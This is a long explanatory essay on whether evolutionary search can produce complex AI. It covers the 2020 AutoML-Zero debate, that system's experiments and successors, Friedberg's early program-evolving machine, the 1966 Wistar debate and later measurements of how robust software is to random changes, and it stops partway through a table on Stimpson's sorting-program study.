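# Can evolutionary search produce complex artificial intelligence? Small successes, large problems and the evidence from biology

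## What is evolutionary search, and what is in dispute?

Evolutionary search is a way of solving problems by computer that is modelled on Darwinian evolution. A program generates candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones, makes randomly altered copies of those, and repeats. The candidates can be anything a computer can store and score, such as a timetable, the shape of an antenna, the wiring of a neural network or another computer program. John Holland introduced one of the best-known forms, the genetic algorithm, in the 1970s. Engineers and scientists have since used such methods on problems where they can recognise a good answer but have no formula for producing one. In 2020, after Google researchers evolved simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, people began to argue publicly about whether evolutionary search could produce complex artificial intelligence.

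### A population of bit strings

A toy problem shows the whole procedure. The candidates are strings of eight bits, each a 0 or a 1. A string's fitness, the score the search uses to decide what to keep, is the number of ones in it, so the best string is 11111111. The problem is useful because the answer is obvious, which leaves only the behaviour of the search to study. Theorists call the problem OneMax, and *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) repeats its nickname, the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories.

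Suppose the program starts with four random strings, 11000101, 01101000, 01001000 and 00100010, whose fitness is 4, 3, 2 and 2. In the selection step, it deletes the two that score 2. It then copies each survivor and mutates each copy by flipping one randomly chosen bit. The copy of 11000101 might become 11100101, raising its fitness to 5, and the copy of 01101000 might become 00101000, lowering its fitness to 2. The program flips bits regardless of the effect on fitness, so only selection gives the process a direction. In the next round, the strings scoring 5 and 4 survive, and the program copies and mutates them. Within a few dozen rounds, the population will usually contain 11111111.

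Practical systems add refinements but keep the same loop. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes several selection rules and an operation called crossover, which combines parts of two parents into one child.

A search space is the set of all candidates that a search could try. Eight bits allow 2⁸, or 256, strings, and exactly one is perfect, so the density of solutions (the fraction of candidates that are good enough) is 1 in 256. Random search, which makes no use of earlier draws, needs 256 draws on average to find the perfect string. The simplest evolutionary search keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time and undoes the flip if fitness drops. Starting from a string with four ones, it needs about 17 tries on average. It needs fewer tries because it can use stepping stones, which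 here are the strings with five, six and seven ones. Each scores higher than the one before and can be reached from it with one flip.

Whether stepping stones exist depends on how fitness varies across the search space. Researchers describe this variation as a fitness landscape, which *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines as a search space, a function f that gives each candidate its fitness, and a neighbourhood that specifies which candidates a single step can reach. If a step flips one bit, a string of n bits has n neighbours. If fitness is height, the search climbs, and a local optimum is a peak. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) defines a local optimum as a string s* for which f(s) < f(s*) for every neighbour s. The highest peak also meets this definition, but the lower peaks are the problem, because every single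 mutation there reduces fitness even though better candidates exist elsewhere.

OneMax has no such traps, but two small changes to its scoring make it much harder for evolutionary search. In the first, 11111111 has a fitness of 1 and every other string has a fitness of 0. The search space is the same and the density of solutions is still 1 in 256, but no partial solution scores higher than any other, so evolutionary search does no better than random search. In the second, fitness is the number of zeros, except that 11111111 scores 9. Selection then drives the population to 00000000, which scores 8, and keeps it there, because all eight neighbours score 7 and only flipping every bit at once would reach 11111111. Much of the argument about evolving AI is about which of these three landscapes the space of intelligent programs resembles.

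Most present-day AI is made by a different method, gradient descent. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the network's error. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the next chapter of the same textbook, attributes deep learning's success largely to the efficiency of that calculation. A mutation, by comparison, is a guess, and evolutionary search gets only one score for the result. Because it needs only that score, it also works on things that have no gradient, such as the text of a program. In principle, it could therefore find a learning method from scratch, including gradient descent.

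### The exchange of 2020

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), a team at Google, started from empty programs and elementary operations, and their search produced small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. *Science* covered the work in April 2020 in a news article by Edd Gent, *Artificial Intelligence Is Evolving All by Itself*. Quoc Le, one of the Google researchers, conceded to Gent that the results were simple compared with the most advanced algorithms of the day. He called them a proof of principle and was optimistic that the approach could scale up to much more complex AI with more computing power and a larger library of mathematical operations for the search to combine. He hoped to discover "something really fundamental" that people would take a long time to work out. Joaquin Vanschoren of the Eindhoven University of Technology, who commented for the article,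 thought it would be a while before the method could compete with the state of the art.

The website Mind Matters replied later that year with *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), which relies on two critics: Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and philosopher, and Eric Holloway, who holds a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence at the Discovery Institute in Seattle publishes the site, according to its *About* page. The institute campaigns for intelligent design, the doctrine that nature shows the work of a designer, which biologists overwhelmingly reject. This affiliation is relevant because the main reply to the critics relies on biological evolution, but it doesn't determine whether their arguments are right, which mathematics and experiment can test.

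Bartlett and Holloway give four arguments for doubting that evolutionary search can produce complex AI. Bartlett appealed to David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorems, which say that no search method is good on every search space. He concluded that success on some problems is no reason to expect success on larger and broader ones. In Mind Matters' *Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem* (2020), Holloway argued that a player can turn CAT into DOG one letter at a time through real words but cannot turn TRANSMUTATION into PERAMBULATION, and that the paths between working programs likewise vanish as the programs grow. Holloway also argued that no algorithm can generate endless novelty, so any evolving system must eventually run down. His other argument was that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights, so AI research needs people inside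 the loop.

The article's summary is that when we pass from small tasks to big results, "the difficulties increase by orders of magnitude". The modest form of this scaling objection is that success on small problems is no evidence of success on large ones. Mind Matters goes further and predicts failure on large problems. That prediction needs separate support, because a lack of evidence for success is not evidence against it.

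### Search cost and transfer

"Small success does not generalise" can mean two things, which call for different evidence. One is that the number of candidates or amount of computation a search needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish the search. The other is that what a search finds on a small task will not transfer to a large one, however easily it was found.

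The average number of tries needed to reach the perfect bit string can differ greatly between two scoring rules, as the table shows. The OneMax figures are for the lean one-flip search, starting from a string that is half ones. The figures for the rule that scores only the perfect string are for random search.

| Length of string | Every one adds to the score | Only the perfect string scores |
|---|---|---|
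| 8 bits | 17 | 256 |
| 16 bits | 43 | 65,536 |
| 32 bits | 108 | 4.3 billion |
| 100 bits | 450 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion tries a second, the number of tries at the bottom right would take about 40 trillion years. Under OneMax, the number of tries grows roughly as n log n, the rate that *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* gives for several classic evolutionary algorithms. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it doubles with every added bit. A computer solves both problems in an instant at eight bits, so the scaling objection is right that one small success doesn't show which kind of growth will follow. Finding out requires measuring the number of tries at several sizes.

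Researchers often compare evolutionary search with random search. Real and colleagues found that evolutionary search's lead widened as their tasks became harder and good programs rarer. This is good evidence of stepping stones, but it does not show that evolutionary search stays practical on harder tasks, because the computation it needs can rise steeply even as its lead grows.

Transfer can fail even where search takes little computation. To save computation, researchers often score candidates on a proxy task, a smaller stand-in for the real one, and a candidate may score well because of a quirk of the proxy. Some of the programs that Real and colleagues evolved computed a setting, such as the size of each learning step, from a formula that happened to give a good value on the tasks used in the search but would not do so elsewhere. The researchers had to find and replace those lines by hand.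 Holloway's complaint that evolved programs rely on "quick hacks" over insight is essentially about transfer, whereas his word ladders and Bartlett's theorems concern how much computation search needs.

Le's hope fails outright only if the critics are right about both claims. If discoveries transfer, a laboratory can search on small tasks, where testing each candidate takes little compute, and use the results on large ones. If the compute needed for search grows slowly with task size, the laboratory can search on the large task directly and doesn't need transfer. Relying on transfer alone has a limit, because a search on small tasks selects only for abilities that those tasks reward. Some abilities that a complex AI would need, such as carrying out a plan over months, may not be among them.

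### The evolutionary argument

The main reply to the scaling objection, called the evolutionary argument, is that a search of this type has already scaled. Random variation and natural selection began with very simple organisms and, without an engineer, produced nervous systems and eventually human intelligence. So no general principle can prevent blind variation and selection from reaching intelligence, and engineers, who can copy the process and improve on it, should be able to get there too.

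Holloway does not accept the premise. In his word-ladder article, he writes that biologists must still explain the pathway from the simplest organism to today's complex ones, and cannot assume that it exists. Nearly all biologists regard the common ancestry of life as settled, and for anyone who agrees, the argument establishes that intelligence was reachable.

The evolution of human intelligence shows much less about how much computation an artificial search would need. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to work with, and imitating all that could take far more computation than any machine can provide. There is also an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to do so almost everywhere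 else, so the human case is weak evidence that success is likely.

### Pure and assisted evolution

How useful the evolutionary argument is to an engineer depends on what people put into the search. In pure evolution, they supply elementary parts, a way to vary them and a way to score the results, and the search has to find everything else. In assisted evolution, the search also draws on human knowledge, which may come from ready-made components, a working program to start from, a person who picks promising candidates, or a language model trained on human writing that proposes the mutations.

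Assistance makes a search easier by changing the landscape. Real and Liang (2020) recount in *AutoML-Zero: Evolving Code that Learns* that automated design had previously mostly meant combining sophisticated parts that experts had built by hand. They observe that good solutions are so dense in such spaces that advanced search methods often do only marginally better than random search. They add that improvements to the search space reduced the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics processors to one in about two years. These gains are large, but a good part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space, and it would be a mistake to count them as evidence for what evolution can do unaided.

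The two camps of 2020 disagreed less about assisted evolution than their headlines suggest. In Gent's article, Vanschoren said the program would do better if researchers seeded it with techniques humans had already discovered, and Le planned to work on that. Mind Matters cited with approval an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which human judgement and evolutionary search together found solutions faster than fully automated search. The dispute is about unassisted evolution, and biology remains the only case anyone can cite of such a search reaching human intelligence.

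AutoML-Zero is near, but not at, the pure end of the range. Real and colleagues chose the 65 operations the search could use, divided every program into separate parts for setting up memory, predicting and learning, and had the programs process one example at a time, which ruled out some standard techniques. They are more careful than Gent, who wrote of "effectively zero human input", and acknowledge that an implicit human bias remains in the search space and limits what the search can discover.

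## What did AutoML-Zero evolve from scratch?

AutoML-Zero evolved linear models, small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and several refinements that researchers already knew. The most useful part of the project for the dispute about scaling is a side experiment in which Real and colleagues measured how much evolutionary search's lead over random search grew as good programs became rarer.

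### Programs that learn

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program that learns from examples. Its small memory holds single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), lists of numbers called vectors (v0, v1) and grids of numbers called matrices (m0, m1). The program has three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict runs with the features of one example in v0 and writes its prediction to s1. Learn then runs with the right answer in s0 and can change the memory before the next example.

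The table shows a hand-written program of this type for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. In the example, the features are 1 and 2, the right answer is 5, and the memory starts at zero.

| Function | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | s3 = 0.1 | size of the learning step: 0.1 |
| Predict | s1 = dot(v0, v1) | prediction: 0 |
| Learn | s2 = s0 − s1 | error: 5 |
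| Learn | s2 = s2 × s3 | scaled error: 0.5 |
| Learn | v2 = s2 × v0 | correction: (0.5, 1.0) |
| Learn | v1 = v1 + v2 | new weights: (0.5, 1.0) |

With the new weights, the program would predict 2.5 for the same example, so one step has halved the error. The four lines of Learn implement the simplest form of gradient descent.

To score a program, the system runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on validation examples that the program has not trained on. It repeats this on several tasks and takes the median result as the program's fitness.

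Real and colleagues picked the 65 operations from the mathematics a student might learn in school just before calculus. They cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers. None of them computes derivatives, so a program that uses gradient descent has to build the gradient from simpler operations.

### The search loop

In the image experiments, each processor core keeps a population of 100 programs, all empty at the start. In every cycle, the system deletes the oldest program, draws ten others at random and copies the fittest. It also mutates the copy 90% of the time. A mutation may insert or remove one instruction, rewrite a whole function at random, or change one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory address. Removals are twice as common as insertions, which stops programs from growing for no benefit. Because the system deletes programs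 by age, even the best one eventually disappears, and its design survives only in its descendants.

Speed mattered as much as the loop. The target task was to tell apart two of the ten classes of tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which the researchers condensed at random to between 8 and 256 to make proxy tasks that needed less computation. Many mutations have no effect, for instance because they write to an address that no other instruction reads. The system therefore runs each new program briefly on 10 training and 10 validation examples, and if it has seen the same 20 predictions before, it reuses the old score. This made the search four times faster, and abandoning weak programs early made it another five times faster.

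Each core could then test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. In their entry for the Humies, an annual prize for results from evolutionary computation, Real and colleagues reported evaluating a trillion programs in a single experiment.

### How cost rose with difficulty

The side experiment used regression tasks with eight features per example. In the linear tasks, the right answer is a weighted sum of the features, and the affine tasks add a constant. For each type, the researchers ran one search for the Learn function alone and another for the whole program. A program succeeded if its error was lower than that of a hand-designed reference. They defined a task's difficulty as the number of random programs tried per success, then gave evolutionary search the same total number of programs as random search.

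Real and colleagues reported each task's difficulty and the relative efficiency of evolution. The last column is the difficulty divided by the relative efficiency. It is approximate because the difficulties are rounded to powers of ten.

| What the search had to find | Random programs per success | Advantage of evolution | Evolved programs per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn function, linear | 10⁶ | 2.9 times | 340,000 |
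| Whole program, linear | 10⁷ | 5.6 times | 1.8 million |
| Learn function, affine | 10⁹ | 150 times | 6.7 million |
| Whole program, affine | 10¹² | 23,000 times | 43 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the computation needed rose by a factor of a million for random search and about 125 for evolutionary search. These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Difficulty rose by orders of magnitude for both methods, as the critics expected, but the density of solutions was a poor guide to how much computation evolution would need. On average, each tenfold drop in density only slightly more than doubled that amount.

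Evolution outperforms random search here because it can build on partial solutions, while random search has to get everything right in one draw. In the affine tasks, the weights and the constant are random numbers of typical size 1. A program that always predicts zero has a typical error of about 3, and one that learns the weights but ignores the constant has a typical error of about 1. The second program still fails the test, but it scores much better than the first, so selection keeps it and later mutations can add the constant.

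Most evolutionary runs still failed. Real and colleagues give the length of each run as 10,000 programs on the three easier tasks and 100,000 on the hardest. Combined with the figures in the table, these lengths imply that about 1 run in 34 succeeded on the easiest task and about 1 in 430 on the hardest, so the method amounted to many short searches, each starting afresh. The researchers favoured evolution by tuning the run length to each task, but they also put it at a disadvantage by counting at most one success per run.

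Four points from two closely related families of tasks are a weak basis for a forecast. The researchers also made the tasks easier than they look by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing each function at the length of that solution. A whole program had 10 instructions in the linear case and 14 in the affine case. Those four extra instructions, with the extra memory and operations they required, made good programs 100,000 times rarer, and evolution needed about 24 times as much search to find them. Without the restrictions, random search would have found nothing, leaving no baseline for comparison. The curve stops at 14 instructions for the same reason, and extending it to programs of thousands of lines would be guesswork.

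### Rediscovering backpropagation

When the data were nonlinear, evolution found solutions but random search found none. Real and colleagues generated the answers with a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights. The teacher multiplied the eight features by a matrix, replaced negative results with zero and took a weighted sum of the resulting values. The search had to find a program that reproduced the teacher's answers.

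When the search used a single teacher, the evolved program contained that teacher's weights as constants. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, no fixed set of constants could work, and the search produced a program that learns the weights by backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, passes the error backwards through the layers to determine how much each weight should change. The evolved code obtains one of the derivatives it needs from a step function, which returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise.

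"From scratch" overstates what the search did in this run. The researchers fixed the lengths of Setup, Predict and Learn at 21, 3 and 9 instructions, and allowed only operations that occur in such a network. The search had to select and connect parts already known to be sufficient. That is still a hard combinatorial problem, but the researchers had excluded most of the wrong programs beforehand.

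### The image experiments

The image experiments came closer to the project's goal. The programs started empty and could vary in length, and Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations. Each of the 20 experiments ran on 10,000 processes for about five days. The researchers ran the search on 36 of the 45 pairs of classes, then used the other nine to compare the best program from each experiment with a two-layer neural network. The evolved program did better than the network in 13 of the 20 experiments.

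The researchers then adjusted the best program's constants and tested it on full-size images. They gave the hand-designed competitors as much computing power for tuning as the evolved program had used for search and tuning combined.

| Two-class task | Linear model | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| Street-view house numbers | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
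| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion items | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The search used only CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, so the other three rows show some transfer to new data. The margins are small, however, and guessing would score 50% on tasks with two balanced classes. The competitors were also deliberately simple. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, did much better on such pictures.

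In one run, evolution first produced linear models with fixed weights, then a faulty version of gradient descent, and then a working one. Later programs used better starting weights, scaled their gradients to a standard length and multiplied features together. Each change raised accuracy by itself, and Real and colleagues attribute evolution's advantage over random search to this sequence.

The best program gained most from weight averaging, a known technique in which a network makes its final predictions with a combination of its weights from many moments in training. Removing it lowered validation accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, more than the program's entire lead over the two-layer network. The program loads the accumulated weights at the end of Predict and restores the current ones at the beginning of Learn. This swap has no effect during training, because Learn always follows Predict,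 but the accumulated weights stay in place during validation, when Learn never runs. A human programmer would probably not have relied on this detail of the scoring procedure.

Further experiments started from the evolved neural network and changed the task. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a learning step that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer. With very few examples, 8 of 30 runs added random noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data, and none of the 30 control runs did. The search therefore adapted its algorithms to the task, though the techniques it found were again familiar.

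In a simplified version of the image experiment, more computing power raised the share of runs that beat a plain neural network from 0% with 10 processes to 10% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. Much of this gain may come from making more attempts. If a run with 100 processes succeeds one time in ten, ten separate runs, which use 1,000 processes in total, will include at least one success about 65% of the time. The single runs with 1,000 processes did no better than that. Better engineering had a clearer effect. With 1,000 processes, none of the 30 runs succeeded until the researchers reused old scores, which raised the rate to 13%. Mixing in the handwritten digits and stopping weak programs early raised it to 53%.

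### Constants that fitted by accident

Moving a program from the small proxy tasks to full-size images exposed a flaw in several of the results. A learning program usually has settings that need to change with the data, such as the size of its learning step. An automatic procedure can retune a setting if it is a plain constant. The best program had only three constants, and a few hundred random trials were enough to retune them.

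Some evolved programs instead used one of the accidental formulas described earlier, such as setting the learning step to the length of a vector. Going from 16 numbers per image to 3,072 gives the vector more entries, which makes it about 14 times longer if the entries keep their typical size. The learning step grows by the same factor, and Real and colleagues found that accuracy could drop sharply as a result.

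They call this hyperparameter coupling, a hyperparameter being a setting of this kind. Performance recovered once the researchers replaced the formula with a constant, so the knowledge in the program was mostly sound, but a person had to separate it from the coincidence. Selection could not do this because the formula and the right constant scored equally well on the tasks used in the search. Longer programs have more places where such coincidences can occur.

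### What was missing

The system could not have found a modern image classifier, however long it ran. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the search space could not express convolution or batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal values using a group of examples. It also had no loops or reusable functions, so the search would have had to find each layer of a hundred-layer network separately, whereas a human programmer can write one layer and repeat it. The researchers suggested adding loops or function calls, which would help with depth but also enlarge the search space.

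In July 2020 Real and colleagues called AutoML-Zero "preliminary work" and said they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". They expected better results as hardware improved and search methods became more efficient.

### What came after

Part of that expectation came true. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023) refined the method for recognising equivalent programs. This sped up the search in AutoML-Zero and three other systems, with equal or better final results. But the study kept AutoML-Zero's search space and small image tasks, so it didn't test the faster search on more ambitious problems.

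The most impressive direct successor to AutoML-Zero, *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023), evolved programs that keep a simulated four-legged robot walking after one randomly chosen leg goes limp. Each program receives 37 measurements and sets 12 motor angles, with no signal that a leg has failed. Two standard types of neural network did not learn to handle the failure despite extensive tuning, and the evolved programs were also smaller and easier to interpret. Unlike AutoML-Zero, the search could create up to six additional functions for a program to call.

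This is an advance on classifying tiny images into two categories, though it is still a single skill on one simulated robot. The researchers also had to intervene by hand. A robot that stands still doesn't fall over, so programs that did nothing useful could survive in the population. Kelly and colleagues set the fitness of such programs to zero, in effect removing a local optimum they had foreseen.

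Other descendants of AutoML-Zero narrowed the problem or gave the search larger parts to work with. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched for the rule that tells an agent how to learn from rewards, and the resulting algorithms worked on problems that weren't used in the search. Gillard and colleagues note that the approach can surpass DQN, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, in certain environments. But the search was given the neural network and evolved only the formula for its error. *AlphaEvolve* (2021), which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's later system of the same name, searched for signals for trading shares, and *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) searched for ways to compute mathematical functions. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) started its search from a human-designed training method instead of an empty program.

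Researchers still try to build networks from elementary operations, and it is still difficult. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) looks for networks that process sequences one item at a time, as language models do. Its search space includes two ready-made components for carrying information from one item to the next, because the researchers wanted networks that could train efficiently on parallel hardware. They acknowledge that this breaks with the principle of building everything from fundamental operations. Even with these components, results varied considerably between runs, particularly in the harder setting.

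None of these successors evolved a general learning system from basic operations that could compete with the best human-designed ones. The robot controller came closest, beating its neural rivals at a specific task. These results don't show that the approach cannot scale, because none of the successors repeated the 2020 experiment on much harder tasks with far more computing power. Researchers used their computers for more productive work instead. *RecRSI* (2026) reviews the automated discovery of algorithms, starting with AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations and moving on to systems in which a language model writes the candidate programs.

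## Why did early attempts to evolve computer programs stall?

Early attempts to evolve computer programs stalled because the number of candidates to test rose steeply with the number of instructions a task needed. Most ways of scoring a program reward too few of the intermediate steps toward a working solution. This explains the stall better than brittleness, the supposed tendency of a program to break after almost any random change, which critics have often blamed. Measurements on real software are strong evidence against the brittleness explanation.

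### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, who was or would soon be a Harvard medical student, used an IBM 704 to test whether a computer could find its own way to do a task. It simulated a simpler computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". Each program had 64 instructions. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and put the answer in a given place.

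In 1958, Friedberg proposed a learner that tries many programs and favours, for each location in the program, the instruction most often associated with success. This method is related to evolutionary search, but it has no population and credits single instructions instead of whole programs.

The paper reported "limited success". The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) quoted Friedberg as saying that the machine had solved its problems but that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the person who discovered static electricity on a comb was to inventing radio. On these very simple tasks, the learner took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

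A learning procedure can do worse than random search if its feedback is poor. Herman's programs either succeeded or failed, so a nearly correct program scored no better than a completely wrong one. The learner also changed one instruction at a time, so each new program was almost identical to the last and likely to fail for the same reason, whereas random programs fail independently of one another.

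Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the procedure by modifying the learner and starting it with some useful instructions in place. It was then only a little slower than chance. They also ran machines without the scoring mechanism and concluded from the comparison that grading individual instructions can help. A sceptic could argue that the changes worked mainly by making the search more random, and so more like the chance procedure that was still outperforming it. It is easier to accept their other finding, that it helped to split a problem into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty, which amounts to supplying the intermediate steps by hand.

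Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, gave a bleaker account of these experiments in 1980. He said that programs of a couple of instructions took hundreds of thousands of generations, that programs of five or six lines rarely appeared even after millions, and that generating new random programs worked better than gradually improving existing ones. The comparison with random programs fits Friedberg's first results but leaves out the progress in the second paper. "Generations" is also imprecise, because the procedure had no population. Since every program had 64 instructions, Lenat's lengths make sense only as the number of instructions a task needed.

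Lenat thought these attempts stalled because the amount of search needed grew exponentially with program length. Suppose that each line can be any of 500 instructions and that only one complete program earns any score. A two-line program then has 250,000 possible versions, so a few hundred thousand random tries have a good chance of finding the right one. With six lines, the number of possible programs rises to about 16 million billion, and a few million tries will almost certainly miss the right one. Real tasks usually have more than one correct program, which makes the search easier, but each added line still multiplies the number of candidates by 500.

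### The argument at the Wistar Institute

Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, thought the problem was more fundamental than large numbers. He presented his case in April 1966 at a meeting of mathematicians and biologists at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) includes his talk and the heated discussion that followed.

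Schützenberger compared a genotype, an organism's inherited instructions, to a book written in an alphabet of about 20 letters. Mutations are like the errors of a typist who doesn't know the language and changes, drops, repeats or moves letters and pages regardless of meaning. Two texts are typographically close if few such errors separate them. Closeness between organisms depends instead on how they are built and how they behave, so two trees are closer to each other than a bush is to a bird.

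Schützenberger used a botany textbook to show how typographic closeness can mislead. An edition that replaces every species' common name with its Latin name has the same content as the original, although much of the text is different. If random letters replace one or two words on each page instead, the text changes much less, but some of the content is lost. Mutation acts on the genetic text and selection acts on the organism, so selection can steer evolution only if similar texts produce similar organisms, at least to some extent. Schützenberger argued that biologists had no principle to explain why they should.

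His evidence came from computers. He said that if we make random typographic changes to a program, the chance of even seeing what the new version would compute is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because "it just jams". Changing whole blocks instead of single letters made no real difference. A self-correcting mechanism could keep mutated programs running, he argued, but it would have to include some formulation of what computing means, and selection on a program's output could not produce it. Even with such a mechanism, almost every mutation would lead to a computation unrelated to the previous one, so selection would have nothing to build on.

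Schützenberger concluded that evolutionary theory had a gap that the biology of his day could not fill. He expected the missing principles to come from physics and rejected the suggestion that his argument implied special creation.

That suggestion came from the session's chairman, the developmental biologist C. H. Waddington. He mainly replied that Schützenberger had created the gap himself by leaving out development, the process in which genes interact to produce proteins, cells and bodies. He also said that a genetic text has meaningful blocks, like paragraphs whose logic carries a reader past most misprints, though occasionally a misprint turns one key word into another and changes the sense. Schützenberger called this a postulate, not an explanation, because that property of the text was what he wanted someone to account for.

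Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, answered with examples of known mutations. Some changes to the gene for tryptophan synthetase disable the enzyme, and an organism that needs the enzyme's product then cannot reproduce unless it gets it from food. Other single changes leave an enzyme working but alter its properties, such as the acidity at which it works best. He said that a very large proportion of single-letter changes do not make a protein meaningless in every environment. Schützenberger accepted the examples but asked again what general mechanism made them possible.

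According to the geneticist Alex Fraser, a computer that changes letters at random will not produce a working program, but one that varies simple genes with plus and minus versions, and then selects among them, reaches good answers surprisingly fast. His example shows that selection is powerful on a smooth landscape, but it is weak evidence that programs have such a landscape, because genes of that kind resemble the bits in OneMax.

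Schützenberger made a better point after Nils Barricelli observed that one could turn *Hamlet* into the *Divine Comedy* letter by letter if the texts in between didn't have to make sense. He replied that the problem was whether a search had any reasonable chance of finding such a path, not whether one existed. The physicist Victor Weisskopf then reduced much of the quarrel to the factual question of what share of random changes leaves something that works.

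### How often a mutation breaks a program

Nobody in 1966 could have measured odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Schützenberger gave an example of what computers could do by then: run a program that takes a hundredth of a second over and over for ten days, or about 86 million trials. If all of them failed, the experimenter could conclude only that success was rarer than roughly 1 in 30 million. Schützenberger reported no such counts, and in the discussion he spoke of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ instead.

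Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often programs still work after random changes to their code. They collected 22 programs with over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests between them. They deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code at random and checked whether each mutant still passed its program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the mutants passed, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Many mutants passed whether the changes were made to source code or to assembly code, the low-level instructions close to what a processor runs.

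Many harmless mutations are possible because there are many ways to write the same program. For example, one sorting method divides a list in two and sorts the left part before the right. If a mutation made it sort the right part first, the final list would be the same.

Schützenberger's figure is therefore wrong by about a thousand orders of magnitude for single mutations of this kind. It would be roughly right for a program that received 2,300 random changes at once, if each had the same 36.8% chance of being harmless. But evolutionary search tests candidates as it goes. On the same assumption, ten untested changes have about 1 chance in 22,000 of all being harmless. A search that tests every change and discards the failures needs only about 27 tries to accumulate ten harmless changes.

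This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, Schulte and colleagues moved whole pieces of code. Random changes to single letters would do far more damage, because most would produce text that the computer can't read as a program. This limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't defend Schützenberger's argument, because he had said that the size of the unit didn't matter. Second, tests can miss damage. However, the researchers found that robustness depended only to a limited extent on how much of the code the tests covered, and that harmless mutants often still did what the program was meant to do. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same conclusion for Java programs and found that some parts of a program tolerate changes better than others.

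A program that survives a mutation doesn't necessarily benefit from it, and selection doesn't favor a mutant that scores the same as its parent. Harmless mutations can still help indirectly by spreading a population over many versions of a program, some of which may be closer to an improvement. Schulte and colleagues tested this by planting bugs in 11 programs and generating 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test. This is impressive for blind variation, but a program with one planted bug is already almost entirely correct, whereas Friedberg's machine had to find a working program in the first place.

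### Stimpson's sorting programs

Genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs by mutation and crossover, became a field in the 1990s, largely through John Koza's work at Stanford. Koza represented programs as trees in which each operation takes its inputs from the branches below it. A search can swap branches between two trees and still get a program that runs, so this structure prevents much of the jamming. His group also evolved electronic circuits that matched patented human designs.

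Clegg (2008), in *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, recalls that such successes led to excited press coverage, but calls the achievements "relatively modest". No one had evolved the design of a car or a house, and engineers usually avoided the problem of scale by letting the search adjust a few variables in an existing design.

In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Stimpson (2011) tried to find out how the computational effort of evolving a program grows. The task was always to sort a list of numbers, but he varied the instructions available. The easiest version offered a ready-made loop and an instruction that compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Another version made the search build its loops from simpler instructions, and the hardest also split comparing and swapping into separate instructions. Each generation had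 20 programs, and the best four became parents. A program's score depended on how far each number ended up from its proper place, so partly sorted lists earned partial credit.

The table shows the results for programs with two variables. The last two columns are calculated from Stimpson's figures. The random-search column shows the number of draws needed for a 50% chance of success.

| Instructions available | Length of a sort written by hand | Random programs that work | Median generations | Programs tested by evolution | Programs tested by random search |
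|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made loop, compare-and-swap | 3 | 1 in 760 | 242 | 4,800 | 530 |
| No loop, compare-and-swap | 11 | 1 in 390,000 | 30,101 | 600,000 | 270,000 |
| No loop, separate compare and swap | 12 | 1 in 31 million | 34,934 | 700,000 | 21 million |

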